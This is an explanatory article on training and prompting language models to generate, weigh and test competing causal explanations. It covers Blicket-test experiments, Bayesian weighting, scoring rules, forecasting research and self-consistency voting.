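# Training language models to reason with several competing causal models

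## What it means to hold several causal models at once

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. People often ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, causal questions, such as why sales fell in March or how a new tram line will affect rents. The chatbot usually gives a single, fluently argued explanation, even when the evidence fits two or three. Some researchers have tried to change this by rewording the request, which is known as prompting. Others train the model further so that it raises and weighs competing explanations without being asked. Both groups hope to make the model's judgments more accurate and to show readers what is uncertain.

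It is harder than it looks to tell whether this training works, because a language model can give very different answers while relying on the same account of cause and effect. We need a fairly strict definition of a causal model to distinguish varied answers from different causal models.

### A machine and two objects

A causal model describes what causes what and, more importantly, implies what would happen if somebody changed something. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, apply the term to any model that distinguishes an agent's actions from its observations. In one of their examples, students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. This pattern helps predict a student's grade, but it is a bad basis for advising a struggling student, because aptitude may well affect both time spent and grades. In the usual notation, a list of correlations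 gives p(y | x), the probability of y when one sees x, but not p(y | do(x)), the probability of y when one brings x about.

In the Blicket test, psychologists use a machine that switches on when the right object is on it, and a person has to find out which objects work and by what rule. If nothing happens when someone puts object A on the machine, but it switches on when they add object B, two causal models fit the result.

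| On the machine | "B does it" | "A and B are both needed" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | off | off | off |
| A and B | on | on | on |
| B alone | on | off | nobody has tried |

Rival explanations are two or more causal models that fit the same evidence but differ on some further observation or intervention. If an effect appears when A and B are both present, two rival models might disagree about whether it would still appear without A, and testing B alone would decide between them. Two accounts that agree on every possible observation and intervention, such as "B does it" and "B is the active one", are the same explanation in different words.

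Repeating the trial with both objects would not help, because the result would be the same under either account. Lange and Kording argue that, in machine learning generally, more of the same data cannot settle whether a hidden factor lies behind a correlation. Settling that takes expert knowledge of which causal models are plausible, or a different kind of data, such as the results of intervening.

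### Putting weights on the rivals

Suppose the person at the machine starts out favouring "B does it", with a weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for "A and B are both needed". These are prior weights, the probabilities one holds before the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule turns them into posterior weights, the probabilities afterwards. One multiplies each prior by the probability that the causal model gave to what actually happened, then rescales so that the weights add up to 1. Both accounts gave the two trials so far a probability of 1, so the posterior weight on "B does it" is

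0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8.

Watching A and B together light up the machine leaves every weight unchanged, and feeling surer of "B does it" afterwards is a common mistake. The trial with B alone moves that weight to 1 if the machine switches on and to 0 if it stays off.

A real machine might fail to switch on one time in ten when it should. The trials so far would still leave the weight on "B does it" at 0.8, since the fault is equally likely under both accounts. But if the machine then stays off with B alone, that weight drops to 0.08 / 0.28, or about 0.29. This makes "B does it" less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a second trial is worth running.

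The arithmetic also compares only the hypotheses on the list. "Any two objects will do" fits the evidence too, and distinguishing it from "A and B are both needed" requires a third object. If "any two objects will do" is not on the list and B alone fails to turn on a reliable machine, "A and B are both needed" gets all the weight, even though it may be false.

A language model asked to "consider the alternatives" has to do three things. It has to produce the rival causal models, including the less obvious ones. It has to weigh them, which intelligence analysts do with a formal procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. And it has to report them to the reader. A language model that does one of these well may still do the others badly. For example, it could list "any two objects will do" and then ignore it, or it could compare the causal models carefully in its reasoning and then tell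 the reader only "B does it".

### Many answers, one causal model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different answers. The answer distribution is the range of these answers and how often each occurs. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model's outputs narrow to one dominant answer or line of reasoning.

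Most current language models also write a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so if a chain starts by naming B as the cause, the rest of it tends to support B. A popular remedy is self-consistency, which means sampling several chains and taking the most common final answer. Research in this area often measures coverage, which is how many of the correct answers appear in the set a model offers, and top-1 accuracy, which is how often its first or only answer is correct.

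The number of distinct answers a language model gives does not show how many causal models it is using. Both causal models predict that the machine will switch on with A and B on it, so twenty chains of thought about whether it will, ten using each causal model, would all reach the same answer. If the question is instead how to switch the machine on, a language model that relies on "B does it" throughout may answer "B", "A and B", or "B and a teacup", all of which are correct. Counting distinct answers would therefore show no variety in the first case, where two causal models were used, and plenty in the second, where only one was.

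In their survey *Uncertainty in Causality*, Cui, Mouchel and Faltings (2025) separate three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric, which is randomness in the events themselves; epistemic, which comes from incomplete knowledge of the mechanism; and ontological, which is doubt about whether a causal link exists at all. With a new blood-pressure drug, for example, patients react differently even under controlled conditions (aleatoric), nobody has recorded their diets (epistemic), and the drop in pressure may have nothing to do with the drug (ontological). In their scheme, one case can have several of these labels. However, aleatoric uncertainty can remain even when someone is completely confident in a single causal model.

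The same stated probability can reflect uncertainty about which causal model is right or randomness within a single model. One person gives 0.8 for "B alone will switch the machine on" because they put 0.8 on a model in which B always works and 0.2 on a rival in which it never does. Another gives 0.8 because they are sure that B works at random four times in five. Their predictions match for a single trial, but for two successes in a row the first person should say 0.8 and the second 0.64. After one success, the first person would be certain of another, while the second would still give 0.8. Asking how further evidence would change someone's predictions is therefore a better test of whether they hold rival causal models than counting answers.

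### What training pays for

After a language model has first learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded text more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends on a check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests, and is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

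Suppose such training uses thousands of puzzles like the machine, where "B does it" is right in 80 percent of cases and nothing in a puzzle shows whether it is one of them. If the language model gives that answer in a fraction q of its attempts, its average reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest at q = 1. Always answering "B does it" gets an average reward of 0.8, while splitting the answers 80 to 20 to match the true odds gets 0.68. So where real doubt remains, rewarding the right answer encourages mode collapse. It also gives a lucky guess the same reward as a careful comparison.

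An alternative is to ask for a probability and score that. Probabilities should first of all be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the statements prove true. Political experts are poorly calibrated. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments from the mid-1980s on, said in an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when experts were 90 percent confident of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time.

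The most common score for single forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Giving 0.8 to "B alone will switch it on" scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it does not. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, such as rain and no rain, so the original version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the score on any yes-or-no question. Both versions are still in use, so comparing numbers from two papers requires checking which version each one uses.

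The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster does best, in expectation, by stating the true probability. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". If B alone works with probability 0.8 and the forecaster states p, the expected score is 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p², which is lowest, at 0.16, when p = 0.8. Claiming certainty (p = 1) raises it to 0.2.

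A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which days are more likely to be wet. Brier gave an example of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The actual forecaster, who had some idea which days would be wet, scored 0.19. But even a proper score evaluates only the stated probability. The two people who said 0.8 about object B get the same score, though only one of them had a rival explanation in mind.

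### Chamberlin, Tetlock and Karnofsky

The advice to keep several explanations going is much older than computers. The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin, in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), described how a scholar offers an explanation, grows fond of it, and begins without noticing to collect the facts that suit it and neglect the rest. The premature explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted one, then a "ruling theory". Psychologists now call the habit confirmation bias, seeking or favouring evidence that fits the explanation already held. Treating the idea as a mere working hypothesis was an improvement, Chamberlin thought, but affection could cling to a hypothesis as easily as to a theory. His cure was to bring up every tenable explanation at the outset and be a parent to the whole family, so that no child became the favourite. (A language model has no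 parental pride that anyone has shown. The nearest thing is probably the pull of whatever it has already written.)

Chamberlin's main illustration was the basins of the Great Lakes. Some geologists said that glaciers had dug them, others that they were old river valleys with blocked outlets, and others that the earth's crust had sagged. Chamberlin thought all three were right and that the real problem was to work out how much each had contributed. This does not fit the machine's arithmetic, in which one account is true and the weights add up to 1. "Glaciers, 0.5" could mean that glaciers did half the digging, or that there is an even chance they did all of it. It is cleaner to treat a combination of causes as one more causal model on the list, as "A and B are both needed" already is. In *Revisiting Chamberlin*, Elliott and Brook (2007) connect his method to a dispute among statisticians over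 whether to test a single null hypothesis or compare several models. They suspect that even many of the method's supporters do not fully appreciate its history.

Chamberlin argued from experience, whereas Tetlock measured how accurate experts' predictions were. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), by Dan Gardner and Tetlock, describes how some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions on politics and economics. The average expert barely beat random guessing and did slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Accuracy depended on how the experts thought. "Hedgehogs", who applied one analytical tool everywhere and were very sure of themselves, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many tools and sources and were happy to say "maybe". *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of Tetlock's book on Overcoming Bias, gives scores on a scale where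 higher is better and the average expert is at 0. Foxes scored 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025, while the best statistical models reached 0.07.

The same summary reports that Tetlock asked experts to think through a set of alternative scenarios before forecasting, in the hope of opening their minds. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios and scored as before, but foxes took them seriously and got worse because they gave too much credit to unlikely possibilities. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 forecasters over 199 events in a later tournament. At the start, the organisers randomly assigned people to different kinds of training, including one that taught them to imagine new futures and entertain more possibilities and another that taught probabilistic reasoning. Training in probabilistic reasoning was the most effective,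 and the organisers dropped the training in imagining futures after a year. Whether people rated themselves as foxes or hedgehogs did not significantly predict their accuracy, though a single self-rating is a crude measure. Scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did predict it, but weakly (a correlation of 0.10). This evidence suggests that considering more possibilities can make forecasts worse unless people also weigh them well.

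Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasts two ways of making decisions in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). One example is choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help humanity settle space. Sequence thinking means building one model of the world, making a best guess at each step and accepting the conclusion. Cluster thinking means looking at the choice from several perspectives and weighing their conclusions against each other. Karnofsky expects cluster thinking to produce better decisions, chiefly because one bad number can ruin a long chain of reasoning. If each step of a ten-step argument seems 50 to 80 percent likely, but one really has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, the conclusion is worthless. Cluster thinking limits the weight given to a shaky perspective, however large the effects it predicts.

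Weighting perspectives by how robust they seem differs considerably from applying Bayes' rule, and it can produce a decision without any settled belief about how the world works. Not all the perspectives are causal models, either. "Experts favour this charity" and "charities of this kind have a good record" are useful evidence, but neither explains what causes what. A language model that consults five perspectives may make a better choice as a result, but it may still have considered only one causal explanation, or none.

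### The case for one good model

Karnofsky thought the world had a greater shortage of sequence thinking than of cluster thinking. Sequence thinking follows a single explicit chain of reasoning, which exposes its assumptions to criticism, produces ideas that convention would suppress, and leads to deeper understanding with study. He would use sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

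*In Defense of the Hedgehogs*, by the economist John Cochrane (Cato Unbound, 2011), argues that Tetlock's experts were making unconditional forecasts, guesses at what comes next, for which correlations are enough. The yield curve, roughly the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, is a good signal of recessions, but a government could not prevent a recession by changing the curve. Economists mostly care about conditional forecasts, such as what happens to output if Congress passes a stimulus. Cochrane thinks one simple framework works best for these, and that people who mix economic, sociological and Marxist perspectives end up "hopelessly muddled".

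This objection matters here because causal models are meant for making conditional forecasts. But Cochrane's evidence is thin. He offers Milton Friedman's 1968 warning that continued inflation would bring stagflation, and Ronald Reagan's principles, both of which are hand-picked successes. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, in Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), insists on comparing methods by their success rates instead of by chosen examples. His own method collects facts from many experts, like a fox, then runs them through one game-theory model, like a hedgehog. He reports accuracy of about 90 percent, which is hard to judge without knowing how often simply predicting "no change" would have been right on the same questions. The economist Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, granted that Tetlock's data don't rule out hedgehogs doing better on other kinds of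 forecast, but that has yet to be shown.

Each additional explanation also takes more text to write and more time to read. Chamberlin conceded that nobody can put more than one line of thought into words at once, and that students would much rather hear that glaciers scooped out the lakes than weigh three causes against each other. He also worried about indecision, writing that in practical affairs, sticking to a poorer policy may do better than wavering between two good ones.

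A single explanation is also easier to refute. On a reliable machine, one trial with B alone could disprove "B does it". Somebody who says "B does it, or perhaps A and B are both needed" has ruled out neither result of that trial and can claim to have been right either way. Stating the weights beforehand largely prevents this, because somebody who put 0.8 on "B does it" is penalized with a Brier score of 0.64 if the machine stays off. Each explanation also remains as easy to refute as it would be alone, provided somebody has written down which results would contradict it.

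## Writing down rival explanations and choosing tests between them

Rival explanations have to be written down before a language model can weigh them. The Blicket test is useful for studying this step because one can list every explanation the game allows and count how many each trial rules out. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the test into a text game. The text places the language model in a room with a machine and some numbered objects, and explains that some of the objects are "blickets", which turn the machine on by a hidden rule. The model moves one object at a time on or off the machine, for up to 32 moves, and learns after each move whether the machine's light is on. It then gets the full record of its trials and has to say whether each object is a blicket. A game counts as solved only if all the answers are right.

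### The bias towards "any"

Each game had four or eight objects, two of them blickets. Under the "any" rule one blicket is enough to turn on the machine, and under the "all" rule every blicket has to be on it. The language model doesn't know how many blickets there are, so with eight objects there are 2⁸ possible sets and two rules, which makes 512 hypotheses. With four objects there are 32. (Strictly, there are 504 and 28, because with a single blicket "any" and "all" are the same causal model in different words.)

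GX-Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemma 3, with several versions of the instructions. All of them did worse with eight objects than with four, and systematically worse under "all" than under "any". The "all" games are not harder in themselves. For comparison, the team wrote an ideal agent, an ordinary program that keeps the whole list of hypotheses and makes the most informative move at each step. It solved every game, and with eight objects it needed about 13 moves under "all" and 15 under "any".

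The language models explored poorly. By the end of an eight-object "all" game, GPT-4o had ruled out about 92 percent of the wrong hypotheses on average, leaving around 40. An agent that moved objects at random ruled out 88 percent, R1 did no better, and GPT-4o mini ruled out 80 percent. In the "any" game, GPT-4o ruled out 99.9 percent.

The models also drew wrong conclusions from good evidence. When the researchers gave them the ideal agent's records, which rule out all but one hypothesis, the models did better on "all" games, but only R1 came close to a perfect score. In one game where objects 2 and 5 were both needed, GPT-4o wrote that object 2 had turned on the machine by itself, which had never happened, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket.

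More reasoning did not fix this. Longer answers tended to be less accurate, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini ruled out hypotheses more slowly in "all" games when set to higher reasoning effort. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify a preference the model already has, though they did not test this.

To compare the models with people, they gave the models an older experiment that had been run on adults and four-year-olds. The participant first sees trials that point to "any", to "all" or to neither. Then the same machine appears with three new objects. A alone does nothing, B alone does nothing, and A with C turns it on. Nobody tries C alone, so both rules fit the results, but A is a blicket only if the machine follows "all". Four-year-olds who had seen evidence for "all" correctly concluded that A was a blicket. Adults and most of the language models still leaned towards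 "any" after seeing that evidence, which is a defensible prior for an unfamiliar machine but not for one they had just seen follow "all".

However, the adults in that experiment only watched. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults choose their own trials in a four-object game. Under the "all" rule, 69 percent of them picked out the right objects, compared with 45 percent of adults who watched somebody else's trials. A third group proposed trials but saw the results of other people's, and only 12 percent succeeded. Adults' trouble with "all" rules therefore comes partly from having no control over the evidence, so calling the models' bias "adult-like" is less apt than it seemed in 2025.

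### What newer models do

The developers have since replaced all of the models in that first study with stronger ones. Samiei and colleagues gave their game to six language models, 24 times under each rule. The table shows how often each player found both the right objects and the right rule.

| Player | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| Adults choosing their own trials | 67% | 94% |
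| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 has nearly lost the bias, and in the "all" games it solved, it needed about as many trials as successful adults did (10.4 against 11.2). *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in games with up to five objects. The instructions said the rule was either "any" or "all", and the model solved every standard game. So a strong model no longer needs much help on small puzzles if it knows which kinds of rule are possible.

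Those puzzles have short lists of possible explanations. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave current models the harder task of repairing simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres. The model can run 15 experiments on about 25 controls and then has to recommend a fix, which passes if it recovers at least 90 percent of the best possible improvement. *ACED* uses realistic names and units but assigns the causal roles at random, so background knowledge does not reveal the answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 53 percent of cases. A simple script that ranks the controls by their correlation with output and then tests them did so in 51 percent.

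In some of these systems, two controls work mainly in combination, like an "all" rule. GPT-6 Astra fixed 61 percent of these systems and Claude Opus 5.5 only 3 percent, so at least one model still has the old weakness. In other systems, two independent causes each account for part of the loss, just as Chamberlin thought glaciers and old river valleys both helped form the Great Lakes. No model fixed more than 6 percent of these, because the models rarely recommended fixing both causes. The script failed on them too, so they are hard for simple methods in general.

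Poor record-keeping was part of the problem. At each turn the model saw only the latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the full history instead, it both found a fix and explained it correctly in 56 percent of cases, up from 41 percent.

### Hypotheses as small programs

GX-Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy that moves some of this record-keeping out of the language model and needs no further training.

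1. Ask the language model for a set number of different hypotheses, each as a short function in the programming language Python. The function takes a list of which objects are on the machine and returns whether the light should be on. For example, "object 1 or object 2" is an "any" hypothesis and "object 0 and object 7" is an "all" hypothesis.
2. Reject duplicates and functions that don't run, and give the rest equal weight.
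3. Run every function on all the trials so far and cross out each one that gets a result wrong.
4. Show the language model the survivors and ask for a move that would disprove them.
5. Make the move, record the light, and go back to step 3. If no function survives, go back to step 1 and list the failures so that the model doesn't propose them again.
6. When the trials are over, ask which objects are blickets, with the surviving and eliminated hypotheses in view.

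A language model may by default suggest "any" hypotheses far more often than "all" ones. Rejecting duplicates and weighting the rest equally prevents hypotheses from gaining weight through repetition. Running the functions prevents mistakes like GPT-4o's claim about object 2, since the computer checks each hypothesis against what happened. Asking for a disproof in step 4 also helps, because language models tend to choose tests that fit their current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this tendency in tests with hidden rules about numbers.

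The researchers tried the procedure in the eight-object game with 16, 32, 64 and 96 starting hypotheses. The more hypotheses it began with, the faster it narrowed them down and the more games it solved, and it no longer did worse under "all" than under "any". GPT-4o had also explored less in "any" games than in "all" games, and that difference shrank considerably.

The prompt for writing hypotheses tells the language model to consider only rules in which one blicket or all of them must be on the machine, while the ordinary instructions mention only "some hidden rule". The first prompt gives a strong hint to a model that would never have thought of "all" by itself, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got perfect scores when both rules were named, which suggests that the hint could matter a good deal, although it is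 a newer model.

Programs also allow a simple check, unavailable for explanations written in English, of whether a causal model is new or only reworded. With eight objects there are only 256 combinations to put on the machine, so a computer can run any two functions on all of them. If the outputs always match, the two functions are the same causal model; otherwise, any combination that gives different outputs is a test that would decide between them.

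### How much a test is worth

In step 4 the language model picks the move by judgment. With the hypotheses written as programs, one can instead calculate how useful each move would be. The standard measure is expected information gain, which is how much uncertainty a test should remove on average.

Entropy measures, in bits, the uncertainty over a list of hypotheses. It is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over the list, where p is each hypothesis's probability. Four equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a single certain one has 0.

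Suppose exactly one of four objects, A to D, turns on the machine, and each is equally likely to be the one. Putting A and B on together splits the hypotheses 2 to 2. Whatever happens, two remain, so the test is worth 1 bit. Putting A on alone splits them 3 to 1. If the light comes on, which has a probability of 1/4, the question is settled and the gain is 2 bits. If it stays off, three hypotheses remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, and the gain is only 0.42. The expected gain is therefore

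1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.42 ≈ 0.81 bits.

Testing A alone might settle the question immediately, but it is less informative on average. Testing all four objects together gives no information, because every hypothesis predicts that the light will come on.

The same calculation works with unequal probabilities and unreliable machines. If "B does it" has probability 0.8 and "A and B are both needed" has probability 0.2, testing B alone on a reliable machine gives an expected 0.72 bits of information. If the machine fails one time in ten when it should switch on, the same test gives 0.48 bits.

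In the Blicket games of GX-Chen and colleagues, the amount of information a language model had gathered was the best predictor of whether it solved the game, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The number of different combinations it had tried was a much weaker predictor, at 0.33, so testing combinations on which the hypotheses disagree matters more than testing many.

The usual calculation covers only the next test, so it can mislead. Some steps, such as calibrating an instrument or getting access to data, have little or no expected information gain but make later tests possible. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) calls these constructive experiments. An agent that always takes the most informative next step will not choose them.

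### Revising a small pool

Equal weights are crude, and crossing out a hypothesis after one wrong prediction is too harsh if the evidence is noisy. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible version. Each hypothesis consists of a short English description and a Python function. GPT-4 proposes a small pool of them, and shorter descriptions start with more weight. After each observation, the procedure updates the weights by Bayes' rule, allowing for some wrong data, and drops unlikely hypotheses and copies likely ones. GPT-4 also sees the whole pool at this point and suggests revisions. It then suggests several experiments, and a program computes the expected information gain of each over the current pool to help choose between them.

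Weighting hypotheses by length makes their prior weights depend on wording, which should not affect how likely they are. In one of their tasks, the prior weight is proportional to one over the square of the number of words. "B does it" has three words and "A and B are both needed" has six, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. But "it takes A plus B" describes the same causal model in five words, and with that wording the weight on "B does it" falls to about 0.74.

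Piriyakulkij and colleagues built the system to imitate human learners, so most of their results concern how well it predicts people's answers, including wrong ones. On 250 puzzles about lists of numbers, it matched people's average accuracy better with five proposals per example than an earlier system did after searching up to 500,000 programs. It also reproduced a mistake people make when they see the numbers 30, 31 and 33. They tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that explanation after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39, although nearly all the numbers are now multiples of three. People do this more when they are distracted, and the system did it more with a pool of 20 hypotheses than with 70. Reproducing the mistake is a success for psychology but a warning for anyone who wants accurate judgments, because a small pool can stay stuck on an early explanation even when the procedure revises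 the pool after every observation.

They avoided language models with extensive reasoning training because they thought such training aims at a single rewarded answer, whereas their method needs many plausible ones. They did not directly compare the two kinds of model.

Giving simple hypotheses more initial weight only helps if the language model comes up with them. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models do this, using puzzles about invented categories. In one, all sorples are dropants and all dropants are gompers. David and Brian are sorples, Angela is a gomper, and all three are rainy. "Every gomper is rainy" explains all three cases. One answer also included "every dropant is rainy", which already follows from the first hypothesis because all dropants are gompers.

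The models tested, which in a later version included GPT-5.4, could often explain all the observations but much less often found the simplest set of hypotheses that did so. On puzzles that needed several hypotheses, most models' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to under 50 percent when the categories had two levels instead of one, although the average number of hypotheses needed rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than an older open model, but they too found adequate explanations more often than the simplest ones. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on such puzzles raised its score by 11 percentage points on the easiest and 1.5 on the hardest.

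These puzzles are about categories, not causes, and they ask for one compact explanation instead of several rivals. Models sometimes restated an observation as if it explained itself, or added hypotheses that added nothing to the explanation. Still, either error would also harm a pool of rival hypotheses, because it would make the list longer without adding a causal model.

### When the right explanation is not on the list

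Equal weights make sense in the Blicket test, where nothing about an object suggests what it does. Elsewhere they discard useful knowledge. Suppose again that one of four objects works the machine, but experience puts 0.7 on A and 0.1 on each of the others. Testing A alone now yields 0.88 bits on average and testing A and B together only 0.72, so testing A alone is the better choice. Starting with A takes 1.5 tests on average to find the answer, while ignoring the weights and splitting the objects in half takes 2. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) states the trade-off generally: the more one knows beforehand about how interventions turn out, the fewer experiments one needs. That holds only if the knowledge is right. The bias towards "any", which the equal weights were meant to remove, is also a kind of prior knowledge.

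A more serious problem is that the true explanation may never be on the list. If the language model drew its hypotheses evenly from the 504 possible ones, a starting set of 96 would contain the right one about 19 percent of the time. The procedure can recover, because it generates new hypotheses once the trials have eliminated all the old ones. But it does not recover if a false hypothesis fits every trial so far. Once only one hypothesis is left, every further test has an expected information gain of zero, so the calculation gives no reason to continue testing.

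In *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how missing mechanisms affect this approach. They simulated 400 systems, each governed by an equation that the initial candidates might not be able to express. The candidates could differ in their details but all leave out the same mechanism, such as an effect that levels off at high doses. They would then agree with each other and with the data within the usual range. With at most 32 experiments, testing where the candidates disagreed most recovered the right mechanism in 57.75 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for a much longer fixed list of candidates.

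Their own method, which they trained on 2,000 similar systems, recovered 89.5 percent. It proposes a new mechanism together with an experiment that would show whether the old candidates can explain the results without it. For the levelling-off effect, this meant testing well outside the range where all the explanations agreed. The method changes the list only when the results are too improbable under every version of the old candidates. It can only build new mechanisms from a fixed set of parts. When the researchers left out the necessary part, the method correctly reported that its parts were insufficient in 88 percent of cases and accepted a false explanation in 5.5 percent.

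Alderete and colleagues found a similar limit with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the right objects turned on the machine only 70 percent of the time, the model's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 77 percent. When the order of the objects mattered, it fell to 20 percent. The instructions had mentioned neither possibility. The researchers added monitors that checked for signs of such rules and suggested them to the model. These helped when the rule changed halfway through a game, mainly by stopping the model from answering too soon, but they gave no reliable benefit when the machine was unreliable or order mattered. Someone also had to think of each possibility beforehand to write its monitor.

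Most everyday causal questions cannot be run as programs. No function takes the events of March as input and returns whether sales fell, and nobody can rerun March with the old prices. Piriyakulkij and colleagues offer a partial workaround. In a simulated shop, where the hypotheses were products that a customer might want, they asked a language model to judge how well each of the customer's answers fitted each product. This produced more informative questions than ordinary prompts did, but the list of products was complete from the start. To explain the fall in sales, the language model would have to supply both the possible explanations and the judgments about how well they fit, and those judgments could reintroduce the biases that the programs removed.

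Even so, one can write down what each explanation predicts about something nobody has checked yet. If a price rise drove customers away, branches that kept the old prices should have sold about as much as before. If a new competitor took them, the losses should be concentrated in the branches near its shops. A branch that raised its prices and is next door to the competitor would not help, because both explanations predict sales to fall there. One that raised its prices but has no competitor nearby would be much more informative.

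## Sampling several chains of thought and combining them

Writing each hypothesis as a program takes some setup and isn't possible for most everyday questions. It is easier to ask a language model the same question several times and combine the answers, which requires no list of explanations and no experiments. The value of this method here depends on whether the sampled answers use different causal models or differ only in wording.

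### Self-consistency

The best-known version is self-consistency, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The usual practice then was to generate one chain of thought by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Self-consistency has three steps.

1. Show the model a few worked examples that reason step by step, followed by the new question.
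2. Sample a number of chains (40 in the main experiments) at a moderate temperature, so that they differ.
3. Set the reasoning aside and return the most common final answer.

In one problem from Wang and colleagues, Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find how far he rode between the stops. The greedy chain from Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains got 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The researchers expected correct chains to agree more often than mistaken ones, which can end at any number.

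On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The gains were smaller on questions that need everyday knowledge. On one set of yes-or-no questions, for example, accuracy rose from 75.3 to 81.6 percent. Five or ten chains gave most of the benefit. Weighting each chain by the probability the model had assigned to its text did no better than an unweighted vote. With a smaller model, LaMDA, voting over 40 sampled chains raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1 to 27.7 percent, while voting over 40 orderings of the worked examples in the prompt, without sampling, raised it only to 19.2 percent.

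Voting has less room to improve newer models' scores on such problems. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested Ministral 3 8B, which has less than a fiftieth of PaLM's parameters, on GSM8K problems. It got 90.7 percent right in a single greedy attempt. Voting over three samples lowered its score to 74.7 percent, apparently because the temperature was too high for that model and some chains contained garbled arithmetic. The same method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 81.3 to 83.3 percent.

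### When a majority helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five independent chains has a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If each chain is right 40 percent of the time, the same sum gives 0.32, so voting lowers accuracy. The table extends this to 25 chains and adds two cases in which the chains are right 60 percent of the time on average but not independently on every question.

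| How often one chain is right | 1 chain | 5 chains | 25 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% on every question | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 60% | 58% | 51% |
| Always on 60% of questions, never on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row the chains are fully correlated, so voting over twenty-five of them is no more accurate than using one. In the row above it, which is probably closer to real use, voting lowers the accuracy of a model that is right more often than not. Whether to vote therefore depends on whether the right answer is the most common one on the particular question, which average accuracy doesn't show.

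The correct answer can win without more than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. With five independent chains that are each right 40 percent of the time, two correct chains are enough to win as long as no two wrong answers match. The chance of getting at least two correct chains is 66 percent. Voting therefore works better for arithmetic, where mistakes vary widely, than for questions with one tempting wrong answer, such as a familiar but mistaken causal explanation.

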